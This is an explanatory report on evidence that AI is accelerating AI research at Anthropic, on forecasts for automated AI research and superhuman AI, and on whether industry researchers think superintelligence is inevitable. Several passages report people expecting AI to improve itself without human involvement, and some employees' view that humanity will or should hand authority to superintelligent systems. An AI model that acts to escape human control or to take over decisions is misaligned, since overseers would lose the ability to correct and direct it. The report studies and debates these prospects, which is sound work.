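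Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if people can clearly define success and grade the result. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR had much less evidence about work that is hard to grade.

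The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly sped up. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its later progress look faster.

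The unreleased models' scores are evidence for a lasting change, and they make it hard to argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. But the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

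METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Brinsa, METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

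Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had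 already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

### From twice the pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI alone speeds up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's numbers give about the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate is roughly 0.7.

If AI speeds up progress that much, it must be speeding up the researchers far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more, using a doubling of the rate of progress as a round figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software, meaning the algorithms that determine how much a company gets out of that computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, better software has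 to supply all the extra progress. If software used to account for half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it used to account for two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Improving software takes both researchers' labor and computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. For software to improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement is harder to find. Cotra guesses that after several months of fast progress, they need to work about ten times as fast as normal to keep up that pace.

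Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, their average estimate of the speedup from the best internal model was about 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the current pace to a date for SAR.

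| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
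| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can feed an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The forecasters track it because a company can't dismiss its human researchers until AI is at least as good at this as they are.

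The dates in the table agree well, but the methods behind them are far from independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic over roughly the same year, and some of the data are the staff's own impressions, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. If Anthropic has sped up less than METR thinks, most of these dates are too early.

Another weakness of the February 2027 date is that it rests on unusual simulation runs. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and Lifland and colleagues kept only runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The model had given so large a speedup less than a 4% chance. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, these runs match the speedup for the wrong reason, and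 we can learn little from what happens later in them. Lifland and colleagues looked for where the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they kept only runs that also had a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

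### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later reconsidered. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out as the cause only the computing power companies use to train the models they release, not the computing power they use to run experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its earlier trend would have given it, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

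Anthropic has probably increased its compute for experiments. Once researchers can test far more ideas, each extra chip is worth more to the company because it shortens the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accounts for this and estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

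On this account, AI is still an indirect cause, because its help to researchers makes the extra chips worth buying. But the difference between a direct and an indirect cause matters for the forecasts. An AI that makes researchers faster can help them build better AI, which speeds them up further, while more computing power has to come from a budget, a supplier or another part of the company.

Tadepalli also doubts the reported speedup of the staff, based on a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI really made every Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, losing AI would slow the company's software progress as much as losing 91% of its computing power for experiments. The company would also be better off dismissing 98% of its researchers than giving up its best AI.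 The 98% figure is so high because, on these assumptions, a company needs about 50 times as many people to match the effect of making everyone seven times as fast.

OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher estimated they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the latest AI, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

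This is better evidence than emoji votes, because the respondents had to consider what they would give up. But it probably understates AI's total contribution, because the question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already did for them. OpenAI may also get less out of its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be above 1.3 but far below 7. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had earlier raised a similar problem with an Anthropic survey, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

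The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short comments. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it sped up by about the same amount, and this is visible even in the scores of public models. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because AI was not yet good enough at coding.

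Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. The explanation would also account for METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers. METR's baseline for all developers runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes OpenAI's fast period, which makes the later pace look less exceptional.

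If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's doubling happened once and need not lead to another. METR's main defense is evidence it saw but could not publish, which convinced most of its team that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's independence is a reason to trust that judgment, but its estimate of AI's share depends on separating causes that all grew at the same time.

These doubts weaken the February 2027 forecast more than Lifland and colleagues' straight-line projection of research taste, which gives SAR by the end of 2027. The February date depends on the claim that AI is responsible for a 1.7x speedup. The straight-line projection assumes no further acceleration from automation. It requires Anthropic to keep up its recent pace, whatever the cause. If extra computing power for experiments produced that pace, Anthropic would have to keep adding more.

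Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence for Tadepalli's view. Its newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI assistance were already decisive, the company with the most of it should be widening its lead. But the comparison covers only public models, and Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind is probably still behind on internal ones.

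### The dates side by side

Others had forecast the automation of AI research before METR's report. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark based this on public information and described the view as reluctant. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Todd, whose comparison of past forecasts found that most people had underestimated AI, extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. In the table, dates from LEAP, AI Digest and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) are medians.

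| Who | When asked | Event | Date or chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027, if the trend continues |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |
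| Jack Clark, in Import AI | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 2026, before METR's report | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
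| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |

Clark and Greenblatt forecast nearly the same event for the same date, but Clark gave it at least twice the probability that Greenblatt did. Neither had seen METR's results. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, Greenblatt based his estimate on too slow a pace.

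Different definitions explain some of the spread in the table, but they make the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project harder to explain. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less ability than TED-AI, yet the LEAP experts' answers amount to only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a more than 20% chance of arriving before 2028.

LEAP's conditions about commercial release, cost and agreement among the panel could easily add a few years to its forecast. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But neither point seems enough to explain the gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and about 50% by the end of 2027.

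### Why the dates are so far apart

Tadepalli's most important objection applies even if METR is right about everything. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly don't dispute that AI could become very good at AI research, but they doubt that this would quickly make it good at everything else. Tadepalli says the AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as another milestone of AI research, so any evidence of faster AI research also moves the model's forecast for TED-AI earlier.

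Some made-up numbers show how much the forecast depends on whether SAR's skill would carry over quickly. Suppose one forecaster sees a 75% chance that SAR arrives early enough in 2027 to matter that year, and a 60% chance that it then produces TED-AI before the year ends. That gives TED-AI a 45% chance by the end of 2027, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Another forecaster who agrees about SAR, but sees only a 10% chance that its skill would carry over so fast, gets 7.5%, and METR's report gives neither of them a reason to move toward the other's estimate.

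Doubters usually argue that AI lacks the data to learn some kinds of work. AI companies can generate as many programming and mathematics problems as they want for AI to practice on, and can check the answers automatically. Running a hospital or negotiating a merger is much harder to practice, because the results take months or years to appear and experts disagree about what a good result is. Tadepalli finds this kind of obstacle generally plausible but is not sure of it.

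Greenblatt's forecasts show how large the difference could be even within computing. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the work was easy and cheap to check and needed little originality. Yet he gave full automation of AI research less than a 30% chance by the end of 2028. AI research includes deciding which questions are worth asking, and no program can immediately check whether that decision was a good one.

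Mowshowitz and others who expect a rapid transition answer that each generation of AI would help build the next. If a shortage of data from hospitals and boardrooms held AI back, a company could run a great many superhuman AI researchers at once to work on ways to learn from less data. The argument is reasonable, but it is about systems that don't exist yet. People learn new professions from far less data than AI does, so such learning is possible, but nobody knows how long even superhuman researchers would need to work out how AI could do it.

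Waiting for experiments could also slow AI research itself. Brinsa notes that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up can still be delayed by a training run. Greenblatt's formula accounts for this only in part. In the formula, if computing power is fixed, ten times as much labor makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. Each extra unit of labor adds less, but the formula has no ceiling, so enough AI researchers could always make up for a shortage of chips. But if some discoveries need a large training run, extra researchers would add nothing past some point.

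*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or which limits it considered. METR's finding also doesn't rule out a limit after the first year, and Cotra's calculation shows why one might appear. Because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. If that help stopped growing, progress would slow again.

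Physical constraints matter mainly for the HLMI forecasts. TED-AI needs no body, and AI research happens on computers, so a shortage of robots would not delay TED-AI or SAR very much, though building more data centers would take time. HLMI also requires machines that can wire a house at lower cost than an electrician. Someone could accept all of the AI Futures Project's dates and still expect HLMI years later, because even after capable robots were designed, factories would have to be built to make them, and the robots would have to become cheap.

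## Do researchers at frontier AI companies think it is inevitable?

Most researchers at frontier AI companies who have spoken about whether AI can surpass human intelligence think it can, and many expect it soon. Few have said that nobody could prevent it. No one has published a representative poll of company staff, so it is unclear how many of their colleagues agree.

The word "inevitable" makes these views hard to tell apart. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is going through a rite of passage with AI that is "both turbulent and inevitable". But in July 2026 he signed a statement asking for ways to control the pace of AI research. In November he warned that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will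 to AI* (2026). So he can't mean that people have no influence over what happens.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls it inevitable that AI will surpass human intelligence could be making any of three claims:

- Such AI is possible. No law of nature prevents a machine from outdoing people at intellectual work.
- Such AI will become feasible. If research continues, people will eventually learn how to build it.
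- Someone will build it whatever anyone else decides. No government, company or public could stop it for good.

If AI that surpasses human intelligence is merely possible, the probability that it is ever built could still be 1%. If it will become feasible as long as research continues, the probability depends on whether people let the research continue and then choose to build the system. Only someone who also thinks that nobody can stop its development should put the probability close to 100%.

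The largest survey to ask about inevitability doesn't separate these claims. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in June and July 2024. Of these, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and respondents could have agreed in any of the three senses. Tech Brew's article *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans at most tasks, but respondents weren't given that definition. The article also notes that the survey predates reasoning models and didn't ask for a date.

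Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so some of them may have been expressing enthusiasm as well as making a prediction. But enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation, because they were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable).

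About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so we have to use smaller and less systematic sources to find out what company researchers think.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies (for this study, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at other technology companies or nonprofits.

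Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops on related topics. The other ten came from participants' recommendations and from contacts made in a training program for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. All three methods were more likely to reach people already interested in AI that improves itself. To counter this, Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

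Almost all participants accepted that AI could come to improve itself. The paper says in one place that all but one acknowledged the possibility, but in another that two clearly dismissed it. Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then at AI research, and finally works without human direction. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it would naturally follow from automating AI research.

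Participants disagreed about when this would happen, how quickly, and what might hinder it. In sixteen interviews, they raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power and five limited data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that it is difficult to train an AI to recognize an idea that will transform a field, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

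Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. By contrast, one academic said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called skepticism part of academic culture. Both groups therefore have social reasons, apart from the evidence, to share their colleagues' view.

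The interviews are good evidence that company researchers think self-improving AI is possible, and weaker evidence that they think it will become feasible soon. The interviews give little support to the idea that nobody can stop it. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines" for automated research, but almost all favored rules to make companies more transparent. One company researcher expected that "the FBI would raid" a company that kept such a system to itself.

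Seven people are also too few to represent thousands. Even a random sample of seven would include no dissenters about 6% of the time if a third of the researchers disagreed with a claim. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus. They used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to classify each participant's position when comparing groups, so the contrast between companies and universities depends partly on how Claude classified the transcripts.

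### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. They include Amodei as well as Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories warn that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no technical or political tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

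The cautious wording attributes to the companies the belief that automated research is close, and uses "could", so an employee who thought it was ten years away could still sign. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Zhao wrote that the leading laboratories would soon have AI that outperforms "even the best people" by nearly every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who has worked on evaluating AI for three years, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

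The statement is good evidence that many employees think people can influence when AI surpasses human intelligence, since anyone who thought that nothing could change the pace of AI research would have little reason to sign. It doesn't show whether they think people could prevent this, because someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive could sign in the hope of delaying it from 2028 to 2035.

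Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described in a comment why AI development can feel unstoppable to the people working on it. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that companies and countries have to coordinate to slow the race.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, explains how this pressure grows. A research process can run only as fast as its slowest step. Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in sessions with Claude is spent waiting for a person to respond. If AI didn't need those responses, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time. As AI does more of the other work, each remaining human step slows a company down more compared with a rival that has dropped it.

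This is an argument that companies will automate their research if left to compete. It doesn't show that automation is inevitable, because an agreement binding all the rivals would remove much of the pressure to automate.

We also can't infer from the number of signatories what share of staff agree. Some who didn't sign may think automated research is far away, while others may dislike petitions or not want their names in public. Not all of the employees who signed do research.

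### What staff told Axios

In November 2026 the news outlet Axios published two reports on opinion inside AI companies. For the first, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

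These employees plainly think that AI can surpass people, although Mills reports that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But they are arguing about whether to continue developing it. One researcher warned of what would happen "if we continue trying to make models much smarter", which implies that the outcome depends on a choice. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. However, one company stopping its training would not necessarily stop anyone else's, so an employee could want their company to stop and still expect a competitor to build superintelligence.

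In the second report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) describes a consensus among "some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent, but doesn't say how many people hold either view.

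Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to give up their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also argued for keeping people in charge. The three were arguing about who should make decisions once superintelligence exists, and none disputed that it will come.

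The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly controls companies and governments. He called this view the "silent consensus" and said that people hold it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they like it.

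Ball rejects the part about control. He argues that if people who held this view five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he agrees that most researchers expect AI to exceed human intelligence eventually. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a published version of the lecture, includes a note that the views are his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees. Ball, a former White House policy adviser, was giving his impression of the industry and didn't survey its researchers.

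The clearest statement that nobody can stop superintelligence comes from an anonymous researcher who builds AI at one of the large companies. In a conversation recounted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he said that "we cannot stop [it] at this point". He expected humanity to end up under the rule of AI, which he didn't want but preferred to extinction. Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found this way of thinking common there. The conversation shows that some company researchers think superintelligence can't be stopped, but it can't show how many.

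Executives who speak under their own names tend to combine confidence about the technology with calls for restraint. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" when introducing a speech about what humanity could gain from AI with enough foresight and restraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They evidently think such limits could work. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their proposal would limit how far AI surpasses people, not prevent it from doing so.

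### No poll of company staff

No organization appears to have published a representative poll of frontier company staff on whether or when AI will surpass human intelligence. Two surveys from 2023 come closest. For one of them, *New Survey*, GovAI contacted 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey asked which safety practices companies should adopt but didn't ask what respondents expected AI to become.

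The other survey, at a small AI safety start-up, did ask for dates. Conjecture (2023) polled its employees that April and received 23 responses. *Conjecture internal survey* reports that 18 respondents gave a usable forecast of when someone would build AGI, and that most chose 2030 or 2035. Of the other five, one rejected the premise of the question.

Without a proper poll, claims about what "people at the AI companies" believe depend on executives, anonymous sources and volunteers. This probably makes company opinion look more uniform than it is. An engineer who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away has less reason to sign a statement about it, call a journalist or spend an hour discussing intelligence explosions with a researcher. Some bias may also run the other way, because employees with alarming things to report may stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

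A useful poll would take a random sample of research staff, guarantee anonymity and ask about the three claims separately. For example, it could ask how likely AI is to surpass people by 2100 if nobody restricts research, and then how likely it is given the restrictions respondents expect. The difference between the answers would show how much the apparent inevitability depends on politics.

### What insiders can see

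Company researchers work with unreleased models, such as the version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis. They also see internal measurements that companies can choose not to publish. Pistillo and colleagues collected some of these measurements. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labor. Pistillo and colleagues also report that frontier companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

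One researcher who had been at a company for years told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remember the arguments against further progress from two and four years earlier, and that those arguments "just turned out to be false". METR's study of Anthropic supported what staff had been saying about the pace of progress.

Even so, access to the newest models hasn't made insiders good at predicting progress. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that she had been surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. She had expected too little progress, so her errors don't suggest that insiders exaggerate.

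AI company researchers' knowledge is most useful for judging whether automated AI research will soon be feasible, because they can watch AI do more of that work each month. It is less useful for judging whether AI will learn to run a hospital, which the companies don't do themselves. As for whether anyone could stop the technology, researchers understand the pressure inside their own companies, but they have no special knowledge of what voters will demand or what the United States and China could agree on.

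### Hiring, money and shared culture

Hiring alone could produce near-agreement at the companies. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. If 51% of AI researchers thought AGI was inevitable, as in the University College London survey, and they were five times as likely as the others to take a job at a frontier company, then 84% of the companies' recruits would hold that view before seeing any unreleased models.

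One way to separate the effect of hiring from the effect of evidence would be to ask people before they join and again a year later. Another is to compare current researchers with those who have left. The four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views on whether the path to automated AI research was clear, while most of the current ones thought it was. Four people are too few to show whether distance from their employers made them more skeptical, they left because they were already skeptical, or they were out of touch with the latest models.

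Staff also have money at stake, since many own shares in their employer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Critics also see a political motive. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also comfort ordinary employees, because working on it seems less harmful if someone will build it anyway.

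Self-interest doesn't explain everything staff have done, though. According to Curi, researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. People who only wanted to raise the value of their shares probably wouldn't campaign to slow the product down. These actions also suggest that many employees think decisions still matter, whatever they say about inevitability.

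Researchers can be sincere and still share the same mistake. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes the people building advanced AI as a small and very homogeneous group, and quotes the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin as saying "We live in a bubble". Lin was talking about not having to meet the people whom AI will put out of work, but a bubble affects forecasts too. Colleagues read the same internal results and discuss them with each other, so a thousand signatures from them are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent conclusions would be.

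### Does distance breed confidence?

O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to AI are less certain about it than people further away. They cite earlier work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggesting that people who work directly on a technology see its weaknesses, while those one step removed see mainly the finished product.

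Field and colleagues found that company researchers were more confident than academics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if working closely with the most advanced models made people doubtful. O'Donovan and colleagues could answer that the confident people they have in mind are executives and evangelists, who are further from the research. In their results, 49% of researchers didn't agree that AGI was inevitable, which is more doubt than executives and evangelists usually express.

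But executives and the public weren't asked that question, so the survey can't show that either group is more certain than researchers are. It is stronger evidence that AI researchers are divided than that people further from the research are more confident. Researchers at firms were more likely than those at universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which fits the argument. However, most firms don't build frontier models, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for how many researchers at firms and universities thought AGI was inevitable.

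## Do any experts think it will never happen, and why?

Some experts think that AI will never surpass human intelligence, but few polls have given them an easy way to say so. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for example, they had to type "never" in a field meant for a number. Three smaller polls offered "never" as an answer. The share of respondents who chose it ranged from 1% to 41%, partly because the polls asked about different things.

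### Polls with a "never" option

In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference that founded their field. The audience, which included every living participant in the original conference, voted on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) said never, another 50 said in more than 50 years, and 23 chose something sooner. The organisers didn't publish the results of the voting, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some of them, including these.

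Many people probably voted "never" because of the phrase "every other aspect". The same day, the audience voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 said never. If the same people voted both times, except for 13 who skipped the question about the brain, at least 22 of the 50 who had said "never" now chose a date. They seem to have thought that people would learn to simulate human thought, but that some part of intelligence would always be missing. A machine could lack that part and still outdo people at intellectual work, so the 41% is a poor measure of how many thought AI would never surpass humans.

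Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They used the easier definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. These are the median years each group gave for three levels of probability.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
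| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI researchers supplied 42% of the replies, so the overall median year for a 50% chance is 2040, even though the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050.

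Respondents could tick a box marked "never" next to each probability. Two people (1.2%) ticked it for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Someone who ticked "never" for 90% may still think HLMI is possible, but gives it less than a 90% chance of ever happening. If everyone answered consistently, 142 of the 170 respondents put that chance at 90% or more, 21 put it between 50% and 90%, five between 10% and 50%, and two below 10%.

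This makes the survey one of the few to measure p with no end date, whereas the 80% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers only the years before 2100. Its forecasts are still conditional, like ESPAI's, on science continuing undisrupted. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. That hardly affects the median date for a 50% chance, but the median date for a 90% chance, 2075, would be somewhat later if they had counted the 28 "never" answers as very late dates.

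About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches, but at least 28 of them also named a year by which HLMI would be 10% likely. They may have misread the list, or meant only that no method would make HLMI probable.

The survey may also have missed the firmest doubters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, but only three answered, too few to show what the rest thought.

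### "More than 25 years" is not "never"

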